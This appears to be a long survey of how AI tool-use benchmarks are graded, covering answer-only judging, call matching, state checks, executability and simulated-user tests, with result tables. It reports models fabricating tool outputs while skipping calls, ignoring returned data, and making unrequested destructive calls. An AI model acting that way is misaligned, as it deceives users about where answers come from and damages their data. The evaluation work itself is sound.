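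Suppose two systems receive the Hailee Steinfeld request, and both reply that she was in *Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse* and that it is streaming in the US on StreamBox, a made-up service. The first system called Search By Title and got the name "StreamBox" from the response. The second called no tools and invented the name. The grader receives the same text in both cases, so it has to give both the same label. A grader that looked up the film could catch a false answer, but it couldn't tell a retrieved fact from a lucky guess or something memorized in training.

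Kirgis and colleagues argue that accepting any right answer because "a win is a win" confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how a system will behave later, under slightly different conditions. The system that looked up StreamBox will probably detect when the film moves to another service, while the one that guessed will not. Guo and colleagues' position is reasonable for somebody who wants only this one answer, but it is a much weaker basis for a benchmark of tool use.

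FAC gives higher scores than SoPR. In the tests with MirrorAPI-Cache, GPT-4o with depth-first search scored 45.3% on FAC and ToolLLaMA 37.5%, each at least 13 points above its SoPR. The two scores use different graders and instructions, so the gaps don't show how many answers were invented.

### Four failures that an answer can hide

*ToolFailBench* gives a better idea of what an answer-only view misses. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining a financial concept, that it should answer directly with the same tools available. Soni separates four failures:

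- *Tool skipped:* the model needed a tool but made no valid call.
- *Result ignored:* it made the call but did not use the data that came back.
- *Output fabricated:* it made the call but added invented details that the response did not contain.
- *Unnecessary call:* it called a tool on a control task.

The tools are simulated, and their responses are designed to contradict what a model is likely to remember. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the price in the training data is about $180. If the model answers $180, it did not use the tool's value, though it may have made the number up rather than remembered it. After the tool responds, the model must answer without further calls, which separates the decision to call a tool from the use of its result.

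A fixed set of rules and two model judges label each run, and the majority decides. The table shows the results for six of the 19 models, in percent. The first four columns cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the control tasks. The bottom row shows averages calculated from the individual results.

| | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
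| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| Average of all 19 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

Skipping the tool was by far the most common failure, at about one task in five. Some of these cases would be obvious from the answer, because refusals also count as skips, but others would not. One model outside the main ranking, glm-4-9b, made no valid calls on the tasks that needed a tool. In several cases it still followed the answer format specified in the system prompt, beginning with "Per" and a tool's name, and then gave plausible figures. A grader like FAC's would probably accept such an answer as complete.

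Models with the same overall score also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B both used tools cleanly on 79.3% of tasks, but Claude ignored results over six times as often, while Qwen skipped the tool more often. Unnecessary calls are even harder to detect when a model's steps are hidden, because the answer may still be good. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the control tasks was 8.9%, compared with 98.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. This measure counts a correct answer as a failure if the model called a tool first, so someone reading only the answers would have seen a much smaller gap.

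The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Average clean use is 71.1% when graded by the rules alone, about four points below the majority vote. Soni reports how well the three graders agreed with one another but not how well they agreed with people. The finance prompt also tells models, in capital letters, to treat a tool's response as the truth, so models with ordinary instructions might ignore results more often.

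### What outside testers can still do

*ToolFailBench* plants values in tool responses, a method that works with any closed model that accepts the tester's tools. A tester could do the same in ToolBench by having the simulated Search By Title return a service name that exists nowhere else. If that name appears in the answer, the model must have got it from the tool's response. A random name is better evidence than a surprising one because a model can't guess it. However, a careful model might reject an unfamiliar name.

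The tester can also record calls on the server that receives them, which avoids relying on the provider's account of what its model did. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) connects its tools to mock business systems that log the arguments each tool received and stored. Testers can use these logs to find cases where the system sent private information to the wrong place before giving a final answer that looks harmless.

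Together, a server log and a planted value distinguish most of the cases that FAC cannot. For the streaming request, the possibilities would be:

| Server log | Service named in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Call received | the planted name | the system used the response |
| Call received | a different name | the system ignored the response |
| No call | a plausible name | the system guessed, remembered or used another source |

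Neither technique works on a finished product unless the product uses a service that the tester runs, such as a website or a connected account. Otherwise, the tester sees only the bottom row and can't tell whether the product invented its answer or looked it up elsewhere.

If a task changes something, the tester can check the result, such as whether a booking now exists. This would help little with ToolBench, where many APIs only look things up. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks responses as well as the final state because lookups don't change the state.

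Repeated trials need no access at all. A common measure is pass^*k*, the chance that a system succeeds *k* times in a row. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, Kirgis and colleagues estimate it as

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

and average the result over all tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A system that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, or only 22%. This shows how consistent a system is, but one that invents a convincing answer every time will look very consistent indeed.

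Repeating a test can't reveal its faults either. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the 25 faulty tasks was therefore only about 1.6%, so from the scores alone they would have looked very hard.

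That kind of check on a finished product requires the provider's cooperation. Kirgis and colleagues propose that companies remove sensitive material from their logs and give independent evaluators controlled access. Sun and colleagues assume that providers will never publish their hidden steps without protection against copying. They consider it promising that Claude Opus 4 returned its full reasoning in encrypted form, although a tester can't read the encrypted text.

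## Can tool use be scored without a model as judge?

A program can grade tool use by itself if it has something exact to compare the model's work with. Some benchmarks supply the correct calls, some supply a known final answer, and others supply the state the tools' data should be in afterwards. Each method leads to different grading mistakes, which are easiest to see on one small task.

Suppose a user wants a double room at the Harbor Hotel on Friday and a seat on that day's 5 p.m. train, and asks what the two cost together. The model has two made-up tools, a hotel service with a `book_room` API and a train service with a `book_seat` API. The room costs £90 and the seat £30. Neither booking depends on the other, so either can come first, but the answer key lists the room first. The hotel service also has a lookup, `get_room_details`, which the model doesn't need because the user has already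 chosen the room.

### Matching calls to a reference

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark that compares a model's calls with reference calls. It uses abstract syntax tree evaluation, in which a parser splits a call into the function name, the parameter names and their values, and a program compares each part with the reference call, as *CONFETTI* (2025) explains for a similar check.

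Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page gives a sample item in which a user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks how likely exactly five sixes are in 20 rolls. The model only has to call `calc_binomial_probability` with the right values. A syntax-tree check scales easily to thousands of functions because it doesn't have to run them.

Some requests need several independent calls. *UniACE* (2026), which turns BFCL's rules into instructions for a model judge, says that function names must match strictly, that the calls count as a set, and that the number of calls must be exactly right. In a run logged on Hugging Face, DeepSeek-V3 made three calls for a request about proteins, and the program searched all three for the first expected call before it reported an error in the function name. The order of the calls therefore doesn't matter. The hotel and train bookings pass in either order, but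 if the model adds the harmless lookup, it makes three calls instead of two and fails.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each trained on a different synthetic dataset, on 200 requests that need several calls to different functions. The models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 5.5%, 10% and 36% of the requests. On another 7% to 10%, the number of calls was right but a function name or, more often, a parameter value was wrong. So most of these failures were real omissions or errors, and few were harmless extra calls.

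BFCL also includes requests where the model should not call any tool. On 240 of these, the same three models each made between 6 and 17 unwanted calls. One model answered "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling `lawsuit_search`.

*Notation Matters* (2026) praises the matching method because it avoids the cost and variance of a model judge. But it leaves out BFCL's "live" categories because, it says, they rely on public APIs whose responses change. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), "live" means that the queries come from real users, which fits better with Patil and colleagues' mention of user-contributed functions and prompts. Changing API responses also couldn't affect the matching method, because it never runs the call.

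The main weakness of call matching is that someone has to know the correct calls in advance. This is easy for the die, where only one set of values makes sense. It is much harder for a typical ToolBench request, such as one for party ideas and a nearby hotel, where several APIs and many parameter values would be acceptable.

### Comparing one step at a time

ToolBench does have recorded solution paths, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, used them as an answer key because RapidAPI's services broke down so often. Their *static* method gives the model the instruction and the recorded path up to some point, and asks for the next step only:

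(thoughtₜ, callₜ) = Agent(instruction, recorded steps 1 to *t* − 1)

scoreₜ = Compare((thoughtₜ, callₜ), recorded step *t*)

At step 3, for example, the model is given the recorded steps 1 and 2 in place of its own. The program then checks whether the model made the right kind of decision (call a tool, answer or give up) and whether it chose the recorded action. It also measures how closely the arguments match the recorded ones and how much of the recorded wording the answer shares. The test doesn't need working APIs, and an early mistake can't affect the later steps.

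The table shows some of the results on tools from the training set, in percent, next to the pass rates from live tests with DFSDT. Shen and colleagues' system, α-UMi, divides the work among three small models, one to plan, one to write calls and one to write the answer.

| | Recorded action chosen | Invented API names | Shared wording in answer | Live pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.7 | 7.4 | 23.1 | 64.8 |
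| GPT-4 | 55.5 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 71.1 |
| ToolLLaMA | 47.6 | 4.0 | 15.3 | 66.7 |
| α-UMi, 7 billion parameters each | 58.9 | 0.6 | 43.2 | 70.9 |

(Shen and colleagues print ToolLLaMA's live average as 60.7%, but its six scores average 66.7%. This reduces α-UMi's lead over it from 10.2 points to 4.2.)

GPT-4 chose the recorded action less often than ChatGPT, although it passed more tasks. The main text says the recordings came from ChatGPT, while an appendix says they came from GPT-4. Whichever is correct, that model departed from its own recorded actions more than 40% of the time. The model version or the prompt may have changed between recording and testing, but many of the departures were probably other reasonable steps. In the booking example, a model that books the train first is marked wrong on the first step, and at step 2 the program gives it a history in which it has booked the room.

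The method is more useful for finding specific faults. ToolLLaMA's rate of invented API names fell from 33.9% to 4.0% when its input limit rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. A pass rate would have shown only that the version with the lower limit was worse. But since every step starts from a correct history, the static method can't measure whether a model recovers from its own mistakes or completes a task.

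### Scoring the whole path

In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the whole path and then compare it with a reference. Their 1,228 tools come from RapidAPI, like ToolBench's, but cover only ten subject areas. They removed tools that returned errors or useless data, rewrote unclear documentation to match how the tools behaved, and kept only one tool for each function. The last step matters most for scoring, because a reference would otherwise name only one of several interchangeable tools.

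There are 5,670 requests. In *parallel* tasks the calls are independent and the reference is an unordered set. In *sequential* tasks each call needs something from an earlier one, such as an airport code, so the order matters. Each parallel task has a simple version that spells out what the user wants and a hard version that only hints at it, such as a request for hotels "with good record" instead of a list sorted by review score.

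Three of the scores need no judge:

- *Exact match* is the share of tasks on which the model used exactly the reference tools. It ignores parameters.
- *Inclusion* is the share of the reference tools that appear in the model's path.
- *Usage* measures whether the parameters match.

Claude-4 also judged whether the final answers were correct. The table gives results for parallel tasks, in percent.

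| | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Usage, hard | Correct answer, hard (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 78.5 | 49.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 66.6 | 77.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Claude-3.7 | 67.6 | 13.5 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 24.6 |

Separate scores make the failures easier to understand. On hard requests, GPT-5 mini found well over half of the tools it needed, but it rarely found all of them without adding others. He and colleagues also found that exact match fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. When ToolBench's own retriever searched the whole catalogue, it found 87.7% of the necessary tools for simple requests but only 47.5% for hard ones, which were worded indirectly. This supports the suspicion that ToolBench's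 detailed instructions make retrieval too easy.

The last column shows what exact match misses. GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%. If the judge was right, at least 59% of the model's correct answers came from paths that failed exact match. Some of those answers may have come from the model's memory, and there is good reason to reject them in a test of tool use. In other cases the model may have made unnecessary calls. He and colleagues describe a request about airports in Zurich for which a model also fetched every airport code in the world. That call wastes time and money, but the user still gets the right information.

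### Checking the answer against a database

A benchmark can ignore which calls a model made and score only its final answer if it has the correct answer to compare against. In *Live API-Bench* (2026), Elder, Murthi and colleagues start from BIRD-SQL, a collection of human-written questions about databases, each with a query that answers it. They convert each query into a sequence of API calls. A question about how many films a studio released in 2020 might become a call that selects the studio's films, another that keeps those from 2020 and a third that counts them. The original query gives the correct answer, so no model has to supply it.

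The benchmark covers 11 databases and has over 2,500 tools, which take three forms: a few general operations, many specialized functions that a model has to combine, and functions that resemble ordinary web services. Every API works and every question has an answer, but the ten models tested completed only 7% to 47% of the tasks, and ReACT agents reached only 50%.

"Live" here means that a model can run the calls. Unlike on RapidAPI, the data stay fixed, so the answers can be checked. The method therefore suits questions with one definite answer. It can't grade party ideas, and a booking has no answer to check unless the user asks for something like the total price. Even then, a correct total of £120 doesn't show whether the model booked the room once, twice or not at all.

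### Checking what changed

*AppWorld*, published in 2024, checks the data that a task leaves behind. It simulates nine everyday apps with 457 APIs and fills them with the activities of about 100 fictitious people. For each of its 750 tasks, a program runs tests on the apps' data after the model has finished. For the booking, one test might check for a room on Friday in the user's name and another for a seat on the right train. Further tests check for *collateral damage*, meaning changes the task did not call for, such as a second room or a deleted contact. The model can make its calls in any order and look up any information.

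GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder "challenge" tasks when the benchmark came out. *AppWorld Normal*, a leaderboard at Princeton, reports two scores. *Task goal completion* measures accuracy on single tasks. *Scenario goal completion* is stricter, because a scenario contains several related tasks and the agent has to pass every test for all of them.

Later scores are higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which draws on public leaderboard runs, lists Qwen3-14B, a small open model, at 73%, GPT-4.1 at 62% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 47%. These runs use different agent programs, and much of Qwen3-14B's lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from extra training or its agent program. All three models are old by late 2026 standards.

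BFCL's multi-turn tasks use a similar check and provide more recent results. They use eight simulated services, such as a file system and a travel site. The program runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) explain in *CAREFUL-Bench* that the model passes if the two copies end in the same visible state and, to cover lookups, the model's results include every result that the reference calls returned.

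Unlike the syntax-tree check, this check ignores extra calls as long as the final state is right. A model that deletes a file and then recreates it gets the same score as one that left the file alone. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore built a second scorer that replays a logged run call by call. They ran each of the 128 functions in the simulators, compared the data before and after, and found that 79 only read data and 49 write it. They classed 24 of the writes as destructive because they delete or overwrite data, move money, affect other people or act on a vehicle. A run passes the stricter test if it passes BFCL's check, makes no destructive call beyond those in the reference, and doesn't repeat a write when repeating it has a further effect.

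The table shows average scores over the four multi-turn categories, in percent. The two xLAM models are small open models.

| | BFCL's check | With the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B loses its lead because it made far more unrequested destructive calls, with 48 in the basic category compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such calls were especially common when the function a task needed was missing, because models used a destructive one instead. Extra steps also cost money, since steps the reference did not need took up to 28% of all input tokens in the basic category, depending on the model.

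No model grades the runs, but people and models still had to decide which functions count as destructive. Kovalenko, Redchych and two Claude models labeled the functions separately and disagreed about cases such as overwriting a file. The two researchers settled these by counting a function as destructive if any of the four had labeled it that way. Scoring without a judge can still be expensive. They estimate that Claude Fable 5.1 would cost $193 per run, more than their $100 budget, so the table has no model of that class.

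### How far does a path stay executable?

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for the first call in a path that goes wrong. A call is *executable* if the tool exists, the arguments fit its documentation, any value taken from an earlier response appears in that response, and the service accepts the call in its current state. A *prefix* is the path up to some call, and it is executable if every call in it is. This needs no reference path, so any order that works gets full marks.

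For a run with *T* calls, let *F* be the position of the first call that fails, or *T* + 1 if none does. Rezaeian and colleagues then define:

- *Prefix executability curve:* PEC(*k*) is the share of runs with *F* > *k*, that is, those that reach call *k* without a failure.
- *Trajectory executability rate (TER):* the share of runs with no failed call.
- *AUC-PEC:* the average of (*F* − 1) ÷ *T*, or how much of each path comes before the first failure.
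- *Recovery rate (RR):* the share of runs with a failed call that still complete the task.

In one example, a model has to delete a contact. It first gives the contact's phone number where the tool requires an ID, and the call fails. The model then searches for the ID and deletes the contact correctly. Here *T* is 3 and *F* is 1, so AUC-PEC is 0, even though the model completes the task. If the first failure had come at the third call, AUC-PEC would have been 2 ÷ 3.

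If *s* is the success rate among runs without a failed call, the overall success rate is:

success = TER × *s* + (1 − TER) × RR

The researchers ran three models on 200 tasks from BFCL's multi-turn set, 200 from ToolSandbox and 164 from τ³-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench. Each model worked in four ways. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on BFCL.

| | TER | AUC-PEC | RR | Success |
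|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Writes a plan, need not follow it | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Follows a plan that a model has checked | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last two methods have the same success rate, but with the unchecked plan about half of the successes came after a failed call. Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, a success rate of 0.74, and 138 of those successes came after a failed call. The other 10 were its only runs without a failed call. It is unclear why models that followed an unchecked plan recovered so often when ReACT recovered from none of GPT-5.4's 61 failures on the same tasks.

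Checking the plan helped less consistently on τ³-bench, possibly because the user's replies made plans out of date. Again, the method with the most success did not always have the best executability. GPT-5.4, for example, completed the most tasks when it followed an unchecked plan, but had the fewest runs with a failed call with plain ReACT.

How much a failed call matters depends on the tool. A rejected contact ID changes nothing, and reading the error may be a sensible way to learn what input the tool requires. The measure gives that harmless mistake the lowest possible score, while a duplicate hotel booking gets full marks if the hotel accepts it. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable path can still do the wrong thing. On ToolBench's live APIs, a service outage would also end the executable part of the path through no fault of the model.

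### One booking, scored seven ways

The table shows scores for three paths for the request at the start of this section. In the first, the model books the train and then the room. In the second, it also looks up the room's details between the two bookings. In the third, it books the train and then books the room twice. All three end with the answer "£120".

| | Train first | Extra lookup | Room booked twice |
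|---|---|---|---|
| Call matching | pass | fail | fail |
| Step-by-step comparison | first step wrong | first step wrong | first step wrong |
| Exact match of the path | pass | fail | depends on how repeats count |
| Known final answer | pass | pass | pass |
| Tests of the final state | pass | pass | fail |
| Executability | no failed call | no failed call | no failed call |
| ToolEval's pass rate | probably pass | probably pass | probably pass |

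The state tests are the only check that passes the first two paths and fails the third, which is the result most users would want. Call matching is better if the extra lookup costs money, and comparing with the known answer would be most useful if the user had only asked for prices.

ToolEval's judge would probably pass the double booking because it can label an answer as solved without reading the calls. The path with the lookup could even beat the path without it, since the win rate rewards exploration and wouldn't penalize the extra call here.

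### What an exact check costs

State tests are hard to add to ToolBench because the tester must control the tools' data. The other exact checks have their own requirements, and the benchmarks that meet them have far fewer tools.

| | Tools or APIs | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 16,464 | a model judge |
| Elder and colleagues | over 2,500 | fixed databases and queries with known results |
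| He and colleagues | 1,228 | reference paths and no interchangeable tools |
| *AppWorld* | 457 | simulated apps and tests for every task |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 128 | simulated services and reference calls |

The simulation behind *AppWorld* took 60,000 lines of code, or about 130 per API, and the tasks and their tests took another 40,000. At the same rate, ToolBench's catalogue would need over two million lines for the simulation alone. Known answers would soon go out of date. Reference paths would last longer, but ToolBench has so many overlapping services that a program comparing a model's path with the reference would reject many good paths.

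A program could still do some of the work of ToolBench's judge. It can check whether each API exists, whether the call has all its required parameters, and whether the service named in the answer appears in any API response. The judge would then have to decide only whether the answer meets the request. In much the same way, He and colleagues use a program to score the tools and parameters and a model to grade the answer.

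## Why do conversations with a user need a different kind of test?

The user who wanted a room at the Harbor Hotel and a seat on the 5 p.m. train put every detail into one message. People often spread such details over several messages and change their minds during the conversation.

Suppose a user asks for a double room at the Harbor Hotel and a train to get there, but doesn't give a date. The model has to ask for one, since any date it makes up will probably be wrong. The user answers "Friday", and the model finds a room for £90 and trains at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. The user's third message is "Book the room and the later one", which the model can understand only by referring to its earlier search results. In the fourth, the user says they meant Saturday, so the model has to cancel both bookings and make two new ones. In the fifth, the user decides to drive, so the model should cancel the train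 seat and keep the room.

A ToolBench task can't test any of this, because the user speaks only once. Later messages also make scoring harder. The user's next message depends on the model's last reply, and the model's correct next step depends on what it has already done. If it never booked the Friday room, for example, it has nothing to cancel. To deal with this, some researchers write the whole conversation in advance, and others have a second language model play the user.

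### Continuing a recorded conversation

In a fixed-transcript test, the transcript contains the user's messages, the correct calls, their results and the assistant's replies. At each user message, the model receives the transcript up to that point, and a program compares the model's next calls with the correct ones.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind, with 314 dialogues and 753 calls to 73 working APIs. (Qin and colleagues counted 53 APIs, probably in an earlier version.) A call is correct if it makes the same database query or change as the recorded one and returns the same result. The dialogues average 2.9 turns. Each cost about $8 because two people discussed it and two more checked it.

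*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) contains 78 conversations that use 28 simulated tools for email, calendars, alarms and similar tasks. After each user message, the model can make any number of calls, which the test program runs until the model replies to the user. The program then replaces the model's calls and reply with the recorded ones and goes on to the next user message.

A conversation succeeds if the model makes every recorded call and takes no wrong *action* (a call that changes something). Extra lookups don't count against it. On the 50 harder conversations, GPT-4 succeeded in 50% and GPT-3.5 in 26%, and about a quarter of each model's actions were wrong. In 32% of its failed turns, GPT-4 called a tool before the user had given the necessary details, often with made-up values. ToolBench's training data also contain such calls.

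### MTU-Bench's scores

*MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring of the three. It adapts older collections of dialogues about flights, restaurants and other everyday subjects, which were already labelled with what the user wanted. The label "flight" became a tool, and "from Charlotte" became a parameter. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts and made up the API results, and experts checked the 431 test dialogues. Because the requests come from the older dialogues, they are closer to what people say than ToolBench's are, although the tools are simulated.

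Let *n* be the number of turns, and let *s*ⱼ be 1 if the model's tool use in turn *j* is correct and 0 if not. The main scores for one dialogue are:

- *Success rate (SR):* 1 if every turn is correct, otherwise 0.
- *Averaged turn success rate (ATS):* (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*.
- *Soft averaged turn success rate (SATS):* the same average, except that a correct turn *j* after the last incorrect turn *i* counts as only 1 − e^−(*j*−*i*).
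- *Task process rate (TPR):* (*f* − 1) ÷ *n*, where *f* is the first incorrect turn, or 1 if there is none.

When a turn needs several tools, *tool number accuracy (TN)* measures the overlap between the set *P* of tools the model used and the set *G* in the reference:

TN = |*P* ∩ *G*| ÷ |*P* ∪ *G*|

Suppose a model handles the hotel conversation perfectly except at the fourth message, where it makes the Saturday bookings without canceling the Friday ones. Its SR is 0, its ATS is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and its TPR is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. The fifth turn comes one turn after the mistake and counts as 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63, so SATS is 3.63 ÷ 5 = 0.73. In the fourth turn, the reference has four tools (two to cancel and two to book) and the model used two of them, so TN is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. TN ignores parameters, so canceling the wrong customer's room would not lower it.

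The table shows results, in percent, for dialogues that need one tool at a time. The hard set includes difficulties such as confusing tool names and the need to carry over details from earlier turns.

| | ATS | TPR | SR | ATS, hard set | SR, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 72.0 | 44.2 | 24.1 | 58.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 58.5 | 25.2 | 14.8 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
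| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| ToolLLaMA | 7.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

ToolLLaMA, the model trained on ToolBench, chose the right tool for 85.4% of single-turn requests but only 32.0% in multi-turn dialogues. Its training on requests that arrive in one message may partly explain the drop. However, the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B, a general model of about the same size, also fell, from 65.4% to 35.7%.

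### What the recording leaves out

A transcript makes precise scoring easy because every model receives the same history and each turn has a known answer. A program can find the exact turn where a model went wrong. The test needs no model judge or simulated user, and a second run with the same settings should give nearly the same score.

When a model is tested on a recorded transcript, the results of its own earlier turns don't carry over into later ones. If it books the 3 p.m. train by mistake, the transcript replaces that with the correct booking, and at the next message the model cancels a seat it never reserved. Shen and colleagues' step-by-step test on ToolBench had the same weakness. The recorded replies also stay the same when the model asks a good question that the transcript's writers didn't foresee, so if it asks which station the user will leave from, the reply is still "Friday".

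Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ATS does not account for the way one error leads to others, and they use SATS to try to correct this. In a check on 50 samples, SATS agreed fairly well with human comparisons of two models (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.93 between the human raters). But the discount in SATS depends only on how many turns have passed since the mistake, so misspelling a song title lowers the score as much as deleting a calendar. The model also never gets a chance to repair either mistake.

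### Letting a language model play the user

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) replaced the transcript with a live conversation. The model under test acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. It has API tools backed by a database, and a written policy to follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what the customer wants. It sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

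In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, the customer wants whichever saves the most money, but also wants to know both amounts. A program scores the conversation at the end:

reward = *r*_action × *r*_output

*r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, which in this example records the bottle's return and no other change. *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the necessary information, in this example the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise each is 0.

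This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions did not specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time. The researchers therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for ambiguities in the tasks it rarely or never solved. Kirgis and colleagues still found faults in the airline tasks when they read the logs.

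The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks.

### Succeeding every time

The simulated customer words its messages differently in each run, so repeated runs show whether an agent can handle such variation. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs.

Take two agents that each attempt two tasks eight times:

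| | Task A | Task B | Average success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 1.4% |
| Second agent | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 50% |

The first agent succeeds in 4 of 8 runs on each task, so it scores C(4, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 1 ÷ 70, or 1.4%, on both. The second agent scores 70 ÷ 70 on task A and 0 on task B, for an average of 50%. A shop could safely use the second agent for requests like task A, but it couldn't rely on the first agent for either kind of request.

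GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸). So it must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

### A user who can act

In technical support, the customer has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has a mock phone with 30 tools of its own, such as one for switching airplane mode on or off. The agent can change the customer's account but not the phone's settings, so it has to explain what to do and find out whether it worked. Formally, this is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act on a shared world and each sees only part of it.

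A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that fix it and tests of the final state, such as whether the phone has service. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the selected tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

Newer models do far better. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) reported results for GPT-5.5, which is older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 96.5% of the telecom tasks, 88.6% of the retail tasks and 88.0% of the airline tasks. These older domains leave little room to distinguish between the best models. A newer banking domain is harder, and GPT-5.5 solved only 45.4% of its tasks.

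### Milestones and minefields

*ToolSandbox*, Apple's benchmark, also has a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, but it checks events during the conversation as well as its result. *Milestones* are events that must happen, and *minefields* are events that must not. One user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
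2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after step 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool, after steps 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number with roughly the right content.

For each milestone, a program measures how closely a turn matches it, from 0 to 1. It then finds the assignment of turns to milestones that gives the highest average while keeping the required order. The final score is:

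score = average milestone match × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0)

Minefields appear mostly in tasks designed to be impossible. In one such task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made that call and scored zero. ToolEval, by contrast, can pass a model on an impossible task no matter what the model does.

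The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. A few of the tools call RapidAPI services, so their responses can change over time, as they do in ToolBench. GPT-4o had the highest average score in 2024, at 73.0, and the best open model reached 31.4. The scores average partial credit, so 73.0 does not mean that GPT-4o completed 73% of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2 when the first message contained all the necessary information and 74.7 when the agent had to ask for more. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell much further, from 63.1 to 37.3.

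Mistral-7B scored highest on the impossible tasks, with 76.8 compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o, mainly because it often failed to call tools at all. A high score on these tasks can therefore be misleading.

### Does τ-bench require one fixed sequence of actions?

τ-bench's program compares the final database with the correct one and doesn't compare the steps. The conversation can therefore vary, and the agent can look up any information in any order. It can also make two independent changes to the database in either order if they lead to the same final state. *ToolSandbox* criticizes τ-bench for requiring the agent to match "a single predetermined sequence", which would rule out corrections and alternative routes, but τ-bench's own paper contradicts this.

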